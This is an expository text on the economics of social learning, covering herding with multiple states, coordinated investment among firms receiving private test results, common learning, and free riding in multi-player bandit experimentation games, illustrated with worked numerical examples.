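Unbounded signals become a very demanding requirement when there are three or more states. Suppose a project is poor (state 1), fair (state 2) or excellent (state 3), and a player's signal is the state plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A very high signal makes state 3 almost certain and a very low one makes state 1 almost certain, but no signal does this for state 2. If states 1 and 3 are equally likely, the best possible signal for state 2 multiplies its odds by only 1.65.

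*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether players learn to choose the best action can depend on their preferences as well as their signals. Its condition for learning is *excludability*: for any two actions, signals can make a player arbitrarily close to certain that either one is better than the other, unless her starting belief already rules that out. Players then cannot get stuck on a wrong action, because someone will eventually receive a signal that convinces her to drop it.

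A player who breaks a wrong herd need not know which action is right. In a simulation from an earlier version of their paper, Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2021) set the true state to 2 and chose a starting belief from which no signal could lead the first player to the correct action. For a while, players switched between the two wrong actions. Their switching gave later players information, and the public belief eventually reached a region where some players could choose correctly. Everyone then settled on the right action.

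Excludability holds for many ordinary investment problems. Suppose the states run from worst to best, and players' preference between any two actions switches at most once as the state improves. For example, investing might be profitable only above some level of quality. Kartik and colleagues prove that players then learn if their signals have normal noise, or any noise whose tails shrink sufficiently faster than an exponential curve.

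In Chen's investor example, preferences switch twice and a wrong herd can last forever. An asset is undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3), and investors receive normally distributed signals as above. Buying pays 1 in state 1 because the price will recover, and 1 in state 3 because investors can ride the bubble, but it loses 1 in state 2. Not buying pays 0. If all three states are equally likely at the start, even the signal most favourable to state 2 raises its odds only from 0.5 to 0.82, still below 1. Every investor therefore buys whatever the signal, and they all lose if the asset is fairly valued.

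A third action can fix this. If investors can also sell a small amount, which pays 2 in state 3 and loses 2 otherwise, those with very high signals sell and those with very low signals buy, so choices again depend on signals. The public belief cannot stall while two or more states remain possible, because each state has its own best action and extreme signals separate the highest remaining state from the lowest. Investors therefore learn from every starting belief, even though signals about state 2 are no stronger than before and nobody in that state should sell.

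If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a very thin left tail and a thicker right one, players can fail to learn even with all three actions. Low signals can still nearly rule out the higher states, but high signals can no longer do the same for state 1. The most extreme high signal multiplies the odds of state 2 against state 1 by 2.72, and the odds of state 3 against state 1 by 7.39. Once the public belief in state 1 exceeds 3/4, no signal can stop anyone from buying. Chen proves that wrong herds on buying then occur with positive probability from every starting belief that gives each state positive probability.

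The condition that fails here, which Chen calls *escapability*, requires that for every action, signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence that the action is wrong. It is weaker than excludability because the evidence need not point to any particular alternative. Where escapability fails, a wrong herd is possible from at least one starting belief. If signals cannot clearly separate some state in which the action is wrong from some state in which it is best, a wrong herd is possible from every starting belief that rules out no state.

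Whether players learn can depend on their starting belief. This cannot happen with two states and finitely many actions, as long as the starting belief gives both states some chance. Chen constructs a three-state example with the same buy-or-not payoffs as above but different signals. If the starting belief makes states 1 and 3 each at least as likely as state 2, everyone buys regardless of signals. From almost every other starting belief, players learn the truth. The exceptions include beliefs that make states 1 and 3 equally likely, such as probabilities of 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14. An unbroken run of purchases then drives the public belief towards one third for each state, where signals stop mattering. If the starting probabilities are 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14, the same run drives the belief towards certainty of state 1.

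An arbitrarily small change in the signal densities can break this result and make wrong herds possible from every starting belief. Chen also proves that the starting belief does not matter if the states have a natural order, higher signals always favour higher states, each state has a single best action, and the states that share a best action form an unbroken range. Most models of investment in a project of uncertain quality meet these conditions.

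### Can anyone tell whether signals are unbounded?

Bikhchandani and colleagues object that no data could distinguish signals that are very rarely strong enough to break a herd from signals that never are. Suppose signals are normal, and therefore unbounded, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the project is good and 0 if it is bad. To refuse when the public odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of investing, a player needs a signal below about −6.4, which occurs less than once in ten billion draws even if the project is bad. If the measuring instrument could not register anything below −6 or above 7, signals would be bounded and a wrong herd could last for ever, but nobody would notice the difference in the data. They therefore treat the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience.

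The objection matters less for how often players end up wrong. Suppose the strongest possible signal can shift the odds by a factor of K in either direction, and investing costs half of what a good project returns. The public belief can then settle only where the odds are at least K to 1 one way or the other, so the final herd is wrong with probability at most 1/(K + 1). That is 1/4 for the bounded example, where K is 3, and less than one in a thousand if K is 1,000. In practice, both the strength of the best signals and how often they arrive matter, because a wrong herd can last a very long time when strong signals are rare.

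The players may not know how strong signals are either, and this affects what they infer from a refusal. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which players know the quality of only their own signals and judge each option by its worst case. A player who considers breaking with the crowd worries that her predecessors were extremely well informed, so she may follow them despite a strong signal of her own. Cascades can then occur and learning can fail, even with unbounded signals.

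Each of these players receives only one signal, but a firm that keeps testing can build up strong evidence from weak results. If each test is right 70% of the time, eleven more good results than bad ones amount to evidence of more than 10,000 to 1.

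## Repeated investment with a continuing flow of private signals

Two firms that keep testing will each learn whether a project is good, but they may still fail to act on it together. Basu and colleagues study two firms that face the same project over an infinite number of periods. Each period, each firm privately receives a new test result, and then both decide simultaneously whether to invest. They see each other's choices but no returns. Given whether the project is good, results are independent across firms and periods. No result is conclusive, and results keep coming whether or not anybody invests. Neither firm can profit alone, as when two manufacturers must both adopt a new battery format before customers will buy it.

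| One firm's payoff in a period | The other firm invests | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, good project | 1 − c | −c |
| Invests, bad project | −c | −c |
| Does not invest | 0 | 0 |

In the examples below, the cost c is 0.4 unless stated otherwise, tests are right 70% of the time, and the firms start from even odds.

In a single-period game, let p be a firm's posterior belief that the project is good and π the probability that the other firm invests if it is good. Investing earns pπ − c on average, so the firm invests only if p is at least c/π. If the other firm is sure to invest in a good project, this threshold is c. If π is below c, even a firm that is certain the project is good does not invest.

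Suppose each firm has run one test and expects the other to invest only after a good result, so π is 0.7. A firm with a good result expects 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.09 and invests. A firm with a bad result expects 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.19 and does not invest. Both firms' expectations are correct, so this is an equilibrium. If the cost were 0.5 instead of 0.4, a firm with a good result would expect −0.01 and would not invest, even though it is 70% sure that the project is good.

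Waiting for more evidence helps. If each firm has run 28 tests, there is an equilibrium in which a firm invests unless its bad results outnumber its good ones. In this equilibrium, both firms invest in a good project with probability 0.985, and each invests in a bad one with probability 0.02. But the equilibrium in which neither firm invests still exists however many tests the firms run.

### Wrong investment ends in every equilibrium

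In the repeated game, Basu and colleagues measure payoffs as discounted averages. The current period has weight 1 − δ and everything after it has weight δ, so earning 0.6 in every period counts as 0.6. A firm with posterior belief p that invests today can earn at most

(1 − δ)(p − c) + δp(1 − c).

The first part assumes that the other firm is certain to invest today. The second assumes that the firm learns the state immediately afterwards, then earns 1 − c for ever if the project is good and nothing if it is bad. A firm can always secure 0 by never investing, so it invests only if this sum is at least 0, which means

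p ≥ c(1 − δ)/(1 − cδ).

At c = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625. A firm that starts from even odds and ignores the other's actions falls below this belief once it has seen four more bad results than good ones, which puts its odds at 81/2401, a probability of 0.033. With three more, the probability is still 0.073. Patient firms persist for longer because a loss today may lead to many periods of profitable investment.

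| Discount factor δ | Belief below which nobody invests | Surplus of bad results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0007 | 9 |

If the project is bad, each firm would eventually learn this from its own tests, even if it learned nothing from the other's behaviour. Its belief that the project is good therefore converges to 0 with probability 1. From some date on, both firms' beliefs stay below the cut-off, and neither invests again.

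This proof does not depend on particular strategies, so it covers every Nash equilibrium of the game. A rival's continued investment can delay a firm's exit, because it may be good news about the rival's tests, but it cannot prevent the exit.

### Why knowing the state is not enough

No such argument guarantees that firms invest in a good project. Even a firm that is almost sure the project is good invests only if it expects the other firm to invest, and the other firm faces the same condition. Two firms can therefore each become practically certain that a project is good and still be unable to invest together.

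*Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2011) gives a sequence of signals with which this can happen. Two laboratories, for example, have instruments that return blanks while they warm up. In each period, the warm-up ends with probability 0.2. One laboratory, chosen with equal probability, then gets its first real result, and the other gets its first exactly one period later. Real results keep coming after that, so both laboratories learn the state. A laboratory that saw 10 blanks knows that the other saw either 9 or 11, and it gives 11 a probability of 4/9.

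Suppose the firms that own these laboratories have one chance to invest, on a date both know, at a cost of 0.6. A firm that has seen only blanks believes the project is good with probability 0.5, so it refuses. A firm whose first real result has only just arrived believes with probability 4/9 that the other has seen only blanks. Its chance of having a partner is at most 5/9, which is less than 0.6, so it refuses too. A firm whose first real result came one period earlier believes with probability 4/9 that the other's first real result has only just arrived, so it also refuses. The same reasoning applies however early the first real result came, so neither firm invests. This holds even if the investment date is a million periods away, when both firms will be almost certain of the state.

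Neither firm is confident that the other is confident. An event is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Noisy tests never make the state common knowledge, because they never make anyone certain of it. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief at a high probability q. An event is *common q-belief* if everyone gives it at least probability q, everyone gives at least probability q to everyone doing so, and so on. When q is close to 1, this is approximate common knowledge. Players have *common learning* if, for every q below 1, the true state eventually becomes and remains common q-belief with high probability.

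Monderer and Samet proved that one can verify an endless chain of beliefs without checking each link. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it occurs, everyone assigns probability at least q both to the event and to the state.

Suppose the two firms with independent tests have tested for 28 periods without investing. A firm is confident if its good results outnumber its bad ones by at least four, so that it believes the project is good with probability at least 0.967. If the project is good, the other firm is confident with probability 0.951. A confident firm therefore gives probability at least 0.967 × 0.951, or about 0.92, to both being confident. When both are confident, each believes with at least this probability that both are, each believes with at least this probability that the other believes it, and so on. It is then common 0.92-belief that the project is good. With more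 tests, all these figures approach 1.

The calculation relies on the firms' results being independent of each other, so that a firm with unusual results can still treat the other's as typical of whichever state holds. Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008), in *Common Learning*, proved that firms also learn commonly when their results are correlated with each other, provided that each firm has finitely many possible results, successive results are independent, and each firm can learn the state alone. Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, illustrates why with two instruments that each read positive half the time and agree three-quarters of the time. A firm whose readings have been 60% positive expects the other's to be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% positive. Each firm expects the other's readings to be closer to normal than its own, so if both sets are nearly normal, both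 firms believe that they are. According to Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Learning Efficiency of Multiagent Information Structures*, the players then reach approximate common knowledge of the state as fast as their own uncertainty about it disappears.

Cripps also asks what happens if some firm can never learn the state fully. Adapting his example, suppose a project is good in states 1 and 2 and bad in state 3, all equally likely. Firm A's tests cannot separate state 1 from state 2, and firm B's cannot separate state 1 from state 3. In state 2, both firms know that the project is good, but neither invests if investing costs 0.6. In states 1 and 3, B thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad, so it refuses to invest. In state 2, A cannot rule out state 1, so it thinks B will invest with probability at most one half, and it refuses too. B knows this, so it also refuses in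 state 2.

Neither obstacle arises in Basu and colleagues' model. The firms' tests are independent given the state, and they remain so after any sequence of choices because the choices are public. The argument about confident firms therefore applies after every history, and Basu and colleagues prove that the firms commonly learn the state whatever strategies they follow, even if they never invest. Common learning makes joint investment possible but does not guarantee it.

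### Waiting, trying and waiting again

Basu and colleagues construct equilibria in which firms eventually choose correctly in both states. The firms use *cool-off strategies*, which begin with a cool-off phase in which neither firm invests and both collect test results. On a date fixed in advance, an investment phase begins, and each firm invests if its posterior belief is above some threshold. The phase continues as long as both invest. As soon as either refuses, a new cool-off phase starts, whose length depends only on the date of the refusal, and another investment phase follows. If a firm invests during a cool-off phase, neither firm invests from then on.

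During the pauses, firms refuse to invest whatever their tests show, so their choices reveal nothing about the results, as in a cascade. But each firm keeps testing privately and knows that the other does too.

The pauses must be long enough that firms are willing to invest at the next attempt. A firm that refuses loses nothing today and sees more results before its next decision, so if pauses were short, a fairly optimistic firm might prefer to sit out one attempt and join the next. Basu and colleagues rule this out by comparing the worst payoff from investing with the best payoff from refusing.

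Suppose each firm can count on the other to invest with probability at least 1 − ε at every attempt if the project is good, and that every pause after a refusal lasts at least T periods. A firm with belief p could invest now and never again, which earns it at least (1 − δ)(p(1 − ε) − c). If it refuses, it earns nothing until the pause is over. At best it then earns 1 − c for ever in the good state, which is worth at most pδ^T(1 − c) today. Investing is therefore better whenever p is above

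c / (1 − ε − (1 − c)δ^T/(1 − δ)).

Basu and colleagues require this bound to be below c(1 + 2ε), which must itself be below 1 − ε. With c = 0.4, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound must be below 0.44, so δ^T must be below 0.0068. The shortest pause that achieves this is 48 periods, which gives a bound of 0.439, while 47 periods give 0.441. With a pause of 22 periods or fewer, the comparison would not even rule out that a firm certain that its project is good would prefer to wait.

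The second condition requires δ^T to be below (1 − δ)(1 − c − ε), here 0.055, which holds for any pause of 28 periods or more. This ensures that a firm never becomes less willing to invest as its belief rises. Each firm then follows a threshold rule, and seeing the other firm invest is always good news about that firm's tests. A pause of 48 periods satisfies both conditions, but shorter pauses may also work because both comparisons are deliberately pessimistic.

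### Why the pauses lengthen

So far the argument has assumed that if the project is good, each firm invests with probability at least 95% at every attempt. The pauses between attempts must be long enough to make this true. If the project is good and the average posterior belief at an attempt is above 1 − ε², or 0.9975, then the chance that a firm's belief is below 0.44 is at most 0.0025/0.56, about 0.4%. Any firm with a belief above 0.44 invests, so each firm invests with probability above 95%, as assumed.

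A firm initially needs 50 test results for its average belief in the good state to exceed 0.9975, so the firms can wait for 49 periods and make their first attempt in period 50. While both keep investing, the average belief in the good state does not fall, because each new investment is good news and new test results favour the truth on average.

A refusal lowers beliefs about the project, and the next pause must be long enough to restore them however bad the earlier results were. A firm's belief in period s is lowest if it knows that both firms have received only bad results, which puts the odds that the project is good at (3/7)^(2s). In a good project, good results outnumber bad ones by 0.4 per test on average, so such a firm would need about 5s further tests to return to even odds. After a refusal in period 50, that takes about 250 tests, and bringing the average belief back above 0.9975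 takes between 350 and 400. After a refusal in period 1,000, even odds alone would take about 5,000 tests. No fixed pause length is enough for every period, so Basu and colleagues let the pauses grow.

This worst case hardly ever occurs, but the proof covers it because a firm must be able to rely on the other after every history, however unlikely.

### Why one refusal must not end everything

Under a harsher rule, where a single refusal ended investment permanently, refusing would be worth exactly 0, and firms would invest at lower beliefs. But a run of bad luck could then end investment in a good project. Even if the project is good, there is a probability of (3/7)^4, about 3.4%, that a firm's bad results will at some point outnumber its good ones by four. A firm relying on its own tests would then have a belief below 0.0625 and refuse. Both firms would abandon the project and could not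 return to it, however strong the later evidence was.

Cool-off phases avoid this while keeping most of the deterrent. At δ = 0.9, a payoff 48 periods away is worth 0.6% of the same payoff today, so a firm that refuses loses nearly as much as it would from a permanent breakdown. When the pause ends, the firms try again with more evidence.

### Correct investment eventually lasts

If the project is good, each firm's posterior belief converges to 1, because its own tests reveal the state in the long run. After some date, both beliefs therefore stay permanently above the investment threshold of 0.44. Both firms invest at the first attempt after that date and in every later period, so there is no further pause.

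Before that date there can be only finitely many attempts, because each failed attempt leads to a pause of at least 48 periods. So, with probability 1, the firms make finitely many failed attempts and then invest together for ever. Combined with the result for bad projects, this gives what Basu and colleagues call *action efficiency*, which means that from some date on, both firms make the correct choice in every period. It holds for any cost and any discount factor between 0 and 1, with pauses chosen to suit them.

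To show that firms would want to follow such strategies, Basu and colleagues start with a restricted game in which firms may use only cool-off strategies that invest with probability at least 1 − ε at each attempt in the good state. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium. They then lift the restriction and check that neither firm gains by deviating. Investing during a pause costs c immediately, because the other firm isn't investing, and it ends all later cooperation. Refusing more often at an attempt doesn't raise a firm's payoff either, by the comparison above, so the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Because the theorem shows only that an equilibrium exists, the exact belief at which a firm invests after a given history remains unknown.

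### What firms earn along the way

A correct choice is worth little if firms make it too late. At δ = 0.9, firms that wait for 49 periods can earn at most 0.6 × 0.9^49, or 0.0034, from a good project. That is less than 1% of the 0.6 they would have earned if they had known the state from the start.

Basu and colleagues prove that, for any margin Δ > 0, sufficiently patient firms have an equilibrium in which each earns at least 1 − c − Δ if the project is good and loses at most Δ if it is bad. The length of the first pause depends on how confident the firms need to be, not on the discount factor δ, so the loss from waiting vanishes as δ approaches 1.

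With Δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the first pause needs about 85 tests. At δ = 0.9999, this delay loses less than 1% of the value of a good project. After the pause, both firms are very likely to be at least 99% sure of the good state. Beliefs in the true state rise on average, so a firm at 0.99 has at most a 1.7% chance of ever falling to the threshold of about 0.41, and the chance that either firm does is at most 3.4%. Otherwise they invest together forever, and each earns at least 0.55 on average out of a possible 0.6.

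If the project is bad, nearly all firms will have beliefs below 0.04 after the first pause. A firm can always stop, so it must expect to earn at least 0 by sticking to its strategy. At a belief of 0.04, the good state adds at most 0.04 × 0.6 to its expected payoff, so its expected loss in the bad state is at most 0.04 × 0.6/0.96, or 0.025.

In this example, a refusal leads to a pause of more than 130,000 periods. More patient firms need longer pauses because each period of waiting reduces their payoff less. Such a pause is almost as bad for payoffs as giving up, but the firms rarely reach it.

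### Reporting results through actions

*Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2020) includes an example in which two firms set prices in a market of unknown profitability, and each privately sees its own sales. A high price is profitable only if the market is good and the rival also charges a high price. A pessimistic firm may still want to charge a high price, just to make its rival more optimistic.

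They prove a *folk theorem*, a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium. Here the range covers nearly every feasible combination that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself in each state. In particular, the players can earn close to what they would if they knew the state and cooperated.

Their equilibrium divides time into blocks. In the first T periods of a block, one player collects signals and forms a view about the state, and in the next T the other player does the same. Since they cannot talk, each then spends one period reporting its view by choosing a particular action. For the next T² periods they play the actions that suit the state they have agreed on, and in the last 4T periods they report their earlier signals in detail. With T = 100, a block has 10,601 periods, and the players spend 10,000 of them acting on the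 agreed state. Players form their views only from signals in the current block, so a mistaken view does no lasting harm.

Sugaya and Yamamoto rely on signals that are correlated across players to give them a reason to report honestly. If one firm's sales are high, the other's probably are too, so each can check the other's report against its own figures. A player whose report does not fit can expect punishment in the next block. The punishment depends on the state, so a player may plan to reward the other in a good market and punish it in a bad one.

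This method fails in the investment game of Basu and colleagues for two reasons. The firms' tests are independent given the state, so neither firm can check the other's report in this way. And if the project is bad, no firm can be forced below a payoff of 0 or earn more than 0, so payoffs can't be used to reward or punish.

Sugaya and Yamamoto also use *ex post equilibria*, in which each player's strategy would remain optimal if everyone knew the state, whichever it was. In the investment game, a firm that knew the project was bad would never invest. An ex post strategy must be optimal in that case too, so a firm following one never invests, even in a good project. Firms do invest in the equilibria of Basu and colleagues because they act on their beliefs about the state. A firm that has wrongly come to believe the project is good therefore invests and loses c.

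Sugaya and Yamamoto assume less in one respect, because they let players' signals depend on what the players do, as long as some combination of actions lets everyone learn the state and no single player can prevent this by deviating. Their published proof covers two players and two states, and an earlier version (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2019) covers the general case.

### One signal each instead of a stream

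Repeated choices alone do not guarantee that players learn the truth. *Strategic Observational Learning* (Migrow, 2023) studies two players who, as in the investment game, move repeatedly and see each other's actions but don't see their payoffs during the game. Here, though, each player receives only one signal, at the start. The state x is a number that may be positive or negative. In each period, each player chooses +1 or −1 and earns x times that choice, whatever the other does.

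Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each signal is x plus independent noise with variance 1. The best guess about x given both signals is a third of their sum, so the players want to know whether the sum is positive. One player draws −0.5 and the other 1.2, so in the first period they choose −1 and +1. Each now knows the sign of the other's signal. A player with a negative signal who sees +1 will switch if her signal is above about −0.84, so the player with −0.5 switches to +1. The other player would switch to −1 only if his signal were below 0.84, so he stays with +1. They agree from then on, and +1 is the right choice given their two signals, which sum to 0.7.

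Migrow proves that this is typical. If positive and negative states are symmetric in the model, it is an equilibrium for players to choose whatever looks best in the current period, however patient they are. They eventually agree on the choice they would have made if they had shared their signals at the start.

But both signals may be misleading. In the normal example, a player acting on her own signal is right with probability 0.75. After the two players have learned everything they can from each other, they are right with probability 0.80; otherwise, they agree on the wrong action forever. Firms that receive a new test result each period do not get stuck in this way, and they would learn the state even if they never saw each other's choices.

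If positive and negative states are not mirror images, or if one player's signal is more accurate than the other's, the players' patience can matter. Migrow shows that in such an infinite game, always choosing the action that currently looks best is not an equilibrium for any positive degree of patience. Suppose a player only slightly prefers −1. If both players choose −1, they will agree from then on and learn nothing more. If she chooses +1 instead, she loses almost nothing now and keeps the disagreement going, which reveals more about the other's signal. In the symmetric case she has no reason to do this, because agreement already settles what the two signals together imply.

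### How far the result reaches

Basu and colleagues show that firms can coordinate correctly, but the theory gives no reason why two firms would settle on cool-off strategies rather than on never investing. Before they start, the firms would need to agree on the dates of the attempts and the lengths of the pauses, although they can't discuss their tests. Every equilibrium does, however, guarantee that investment in a bad project ends.

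The model has two firms and two states. Basu and colleagues expect it to be straightforward to extend to any finite number of each, but they do not do so. They do not know whether their result holds whenever players commonly learn the state, which would cover firms that use the same laboratory or read the same reports. Their proof relies at several points on the two firms' tests being independent. In particular, it requires that a firm's own results help it predict the other's actions only by informing it about the state.

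It also relies on the signals being bounded, which limits how pessimistic a firm can be at any given date. That limit determines how long the next pause must be. Bounded signals allow permanent wrong herds when each player moves once, but here they keep the pauses finite, because each firm can add up as many weak results as it needs.

The assumption with the greatest effect is that results arrive whether or not the firms invest. Basu and colleagues describe this as equivalent to each firm seeing a noisy return on every investment, including those it did not make. They believe the conclusions would hold if results depended on the firms' choices, as long as every choice, including not investing, produced some evidence. If a firm could learn only by investing, it would end a cool-off phase with the same belief it had at the start, so a pause of any length could not rescue a good project after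 an unlucky run of tests.

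## Costly experiments: free riding and encouragement

If firms can learn only by investing, evidence costs money, and each firm would rather let its rival pay for it. Economists study this problem with the *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two levers. The *safe arm* has a known payoff. The *risky arm* is either good or bad, and only using it produces evidence about which it is. An *experiment*, or trial, is a use of the risky arm while its quality is still in doubt. In the games below, several players have copies of the same machine, so the risky arm is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. Players can learn from each other, but unlike the two firms that had to invest together, they do not affect each other's payoffs from an arm.

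In the main example below, each use of the risky arm costs 1. A good arm returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and a bad arm always returns 0. The safe arm pays 0, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and players start with even odds that the risky arm is good. One success proves that the arm is good, and a player who knows this earns 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 per period on average from using it. A failure multiplies the odds on a good arm by 0.8, because a good arm fails with probability 0.8 and a bad arm always fails.

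| Failed trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the arm is good | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.339 | 0.291 | 0.247 | 0.208 | 0.173 |

Suppose a player on her own, with belief p, tries once more and will give up if she fails. She expects to earn 2p − 1 now. With probability 0.2p she succeeds and earns 1 in every later period, which is worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 today. The trial is therefore worth 2p − 1 + 1.8p = 3.8p − 1, which is positive if p is above 0.263. If every trial fails, she stops after five, at a belief of 0.247. After the first failure, she expects to lose money in the period of each further trial and continues only for what she may learn.

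### Two opposing effects of company

In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) analysed a game in which several players face the same bandit and see each other's choices and results. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, describe the risky arm in that model as paying a continuous stream with random noise, so good and bad news arrives all the time and the players' shared belief moves up and down in tiny steps.

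The presence of other players affects experimentation in two ways. *Free riding*, which means learning from others' experiments instead of running one's own, reduces it. The *encouragement effect* increases it, because a player's good result today would make the others more optimistic, and she could then learn from the further experiments they run.

*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) gives an example that shows the size of both encouragement and free riding. Five players can each earn 1 per unit of time from the safe arm, while the risky arm pays 1.6 on average if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. A lone player stops experimenting when the belief that the risky arm is good falls to 0.45. Players who maximised their joint payoff would continue down to 0.27. In the equilibrium where everyone follows the same strategy and responds only to the current belief,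 they stop at 0.40. Encouragement takes them a little further than they would go alone, but free riding stops them well short of the optimum. Free riding also slows them down, because they use the risky arm full-time only above 0.53 and divide their time between the arms from there down to 0.40, whereas the joint optimum has everyone using it full-time until the belief reaches 0.27.

### When one success settles the question

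Keller and colleagues studied a simpler risky arm, which pays lump sums at random times if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Their examples are health authorities testing a drug that either works or does nothing, and oil companies exploring a site that may be barren. As in the main example, a single success proves that the arm is good.

The encouragement effect disappears when a player learns everything she wanted to know from one success. She can make the others more willing to experiment only by having a success, and after that their experiments are of no use to her. If she fails, the others become less willing to experiment.

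Suppose the safe arm pays s per unit of time and a good risky arm pays g on average, with successes arriving at rate λ. If players discount the future at rate r, then N players who maximise their joint payoff should stop at the belief

p\*(N) = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r/λ.

If g = 2s and r = λ, the efficient cutoff is 1/(N + 2). A lone player should stop experimenting at a belief of 1/3, two players at 1/4 and ten at 1/12, because more players benefit from each discovery. In the equilibrium where all players use the same strategy, however, they stop at 1/3 whatever their number. Ten players therefore collect no more evidence than one would. If they started at a belief of 1/2 and stopped at the efficient cutoff, they would collect 3.5 times as much.

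Players stop experimenting too early because each bears the whole cost of her own trial but counts only her own gain from the information. At the efficient stopping point, the N players' combined gain just covers the cost of a trial, so each player's own gain covers only 1/N of that cost.

They are also slow. With the same numbers and two players, the equilibrium formula of Keller and colleagues implies that each player uses the risky arm full-time only above a belief of 0.456. At 0.4 she gives it 14% of her time. Near 1/3 her effort falls so quickly that the belief approaches this value without reaching it, so on a bad arm experimentation keeps shrinking toward zero but has no definite last trial.

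Players can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues find equilibria for two players in which both use the risky arm at high beliefs, exactly one does at intermediate beliefs, and neither does at beliefs below 1/3. One player cannot do all the experimenting in the intermediate range, because the other would then have so much to gain from further learning that, at slightly higher beliefs, she would experiment whatever he did, and he would stop. So they must swap roles at least once. The more evenly they share the experimenting, the faster they learn and the better off they are on average.

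If players take turns experimenting and switch infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, nobody ever makes a last trial. The total amount of experimentation can then come close to the efficient amount, but it still takes longer than is efficient. Hörner and colleagues add that these equilibria exist only in continuous time, and that no similar equilibrium exists with a fixed interval between choices, however short.

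### Counting the trials

Trials are easier to count when players choose in turn. In the main example, suppose two players each choose once per period and the results are public. If they maximised their joint payoff, they would behave like one player who chooses twice per period and discounts by √0.9, or 0.949, between choices. A success would then be worth 0.949/0.051 = 18.5 instead of 9, and a last trial would be worth 2p − 1 + 3.7p. They should continue as long as the belief p is above 0.176, so they should give up after seven failed trials.

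In equilibrium the players give up after five failed trials. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, prove that this total is the same in every Nash equilibrium of the game with public results. Trials of a bad arm must stop at some point, because at very low beliefs a player would do better by always choosing the safe arm. Whoever makes the last trial knows that nobody will experiment after a failure, so she faces the same choice as a lone player and will not try the arm if the belief is below 0.263. The players also cannot stop before the fifth trial, because at a belief of 0.291 a player who expects nobody else to experiment would gain by doing so herself.

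Players who choose simultaneously do hardly any better. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012) shows that when results are public, the total number of trials run by two such players differs from a lone player's by at most one.

Theory determines the number of trials but not who makes them. After four failures, the fifth trial is worth 0.10 to the player who makes it and 0.52 to a player who watches, so each would like the other to make it. In some equilibria the players make all five trials in a row, and in others they choose the safe arm at random for a while before one of them makes the next trial.

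### Strategies that remember

In the equilibria of Bolton and Harris and of Keller and colleagues, players respond only to the current belief, so a player who skips a trial loses only the evidence it would have produced. Hörner and colleagues let players also respond to what others did earlier. In their equilibria, everyone uses the risky arm when the belief is above a low threshold. If one player switches to the safe arm, the others stop experimenting, unless the belief is very high, until a random draw returns play to normal.

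In their example with five players, a lone player stops experimenting at a belief of 0.45 and efficient players stop at 0.27. Suppose the belief is 0.30 and one player considers skipping a trial. The others would then stop, and so would she, since 0.30 is too low for her to continue alone. She therefore weighs the cost of one trial against the information from all five, as someone maximising the joint payoff would. Hörner and colleagues prove that when payoffs contain informative continuous noise, as in Bolton and Harris's model, players can get arbitrarily close to efficiency if the interval between choices is short enough.

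The threat works because good news moves the belief only slightly. After a good result the belief might be 0.31, where players can still carry out the punishment. Skipping an experiment also loses more than it saves when the interval between choices, Δ, is short enough. It saves a cost proportional to Δ but forgoes future benefits of at least the order of Δ^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the forgone benefits are at least ten times the saved cost at Δ = 0.0001, and this ratio grows as Δ shrinks.

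The threat of punishment fails when a single success proves that the risky arm is good. If a player skips the last trial and one of the others succeeds, everyone uses the risky arm for ever, and nobody can punish her. If the others all fail, everyone stops anyway. She therefore makes the last trial only if it is worthwhile for her alone. Hörner and colleagues confirm that in this case no equilibrium continues experimentation below the lone player's cut-off. Strategies that depend on past play can still prevent slow experimentation, since players can use the risky arm full-time until they reach that cut-off.

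If a bad arm also pays out occasionally, a success is evidence that the arm is good but not proof, and the result lies in between. In a version of the five-player example without the continuous noise, a good arm pays lump sums at rate 1 and a bad one at rate 0.2. In the best equilibrium with memory, players experiment until the belief falls to 0.399. The cutoff is 0.450 for players who respond only to the belief, 0.455 for a lone player and 0.270 for efficient players. The players cannot reach 0.270 because a success there would raise the belief to 0.65, where a player would keep experimenting even if the others punished her by stopping.

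These are the best equilibria for each case. Equilibria in which players respond only to the belief still exist, and the worst equilibria with memory leave players no better off than they would be alone.

### Private results, when players can talk

Firms often see what a rival does but not what it earns. Heidhues and colleagues let two players keep their results private and send each other messages before each choice. The messages are free and nobody can check them, but players have little reason to lie. A player who has had a success already knows that the risky arm is good and loses nothing by saying so. If he falsely reports a success, the other player uses the risky arm forever and stops sending meaningful messages, so he can no longer learn from them. The players can therefore achieve anything that they could with public results.

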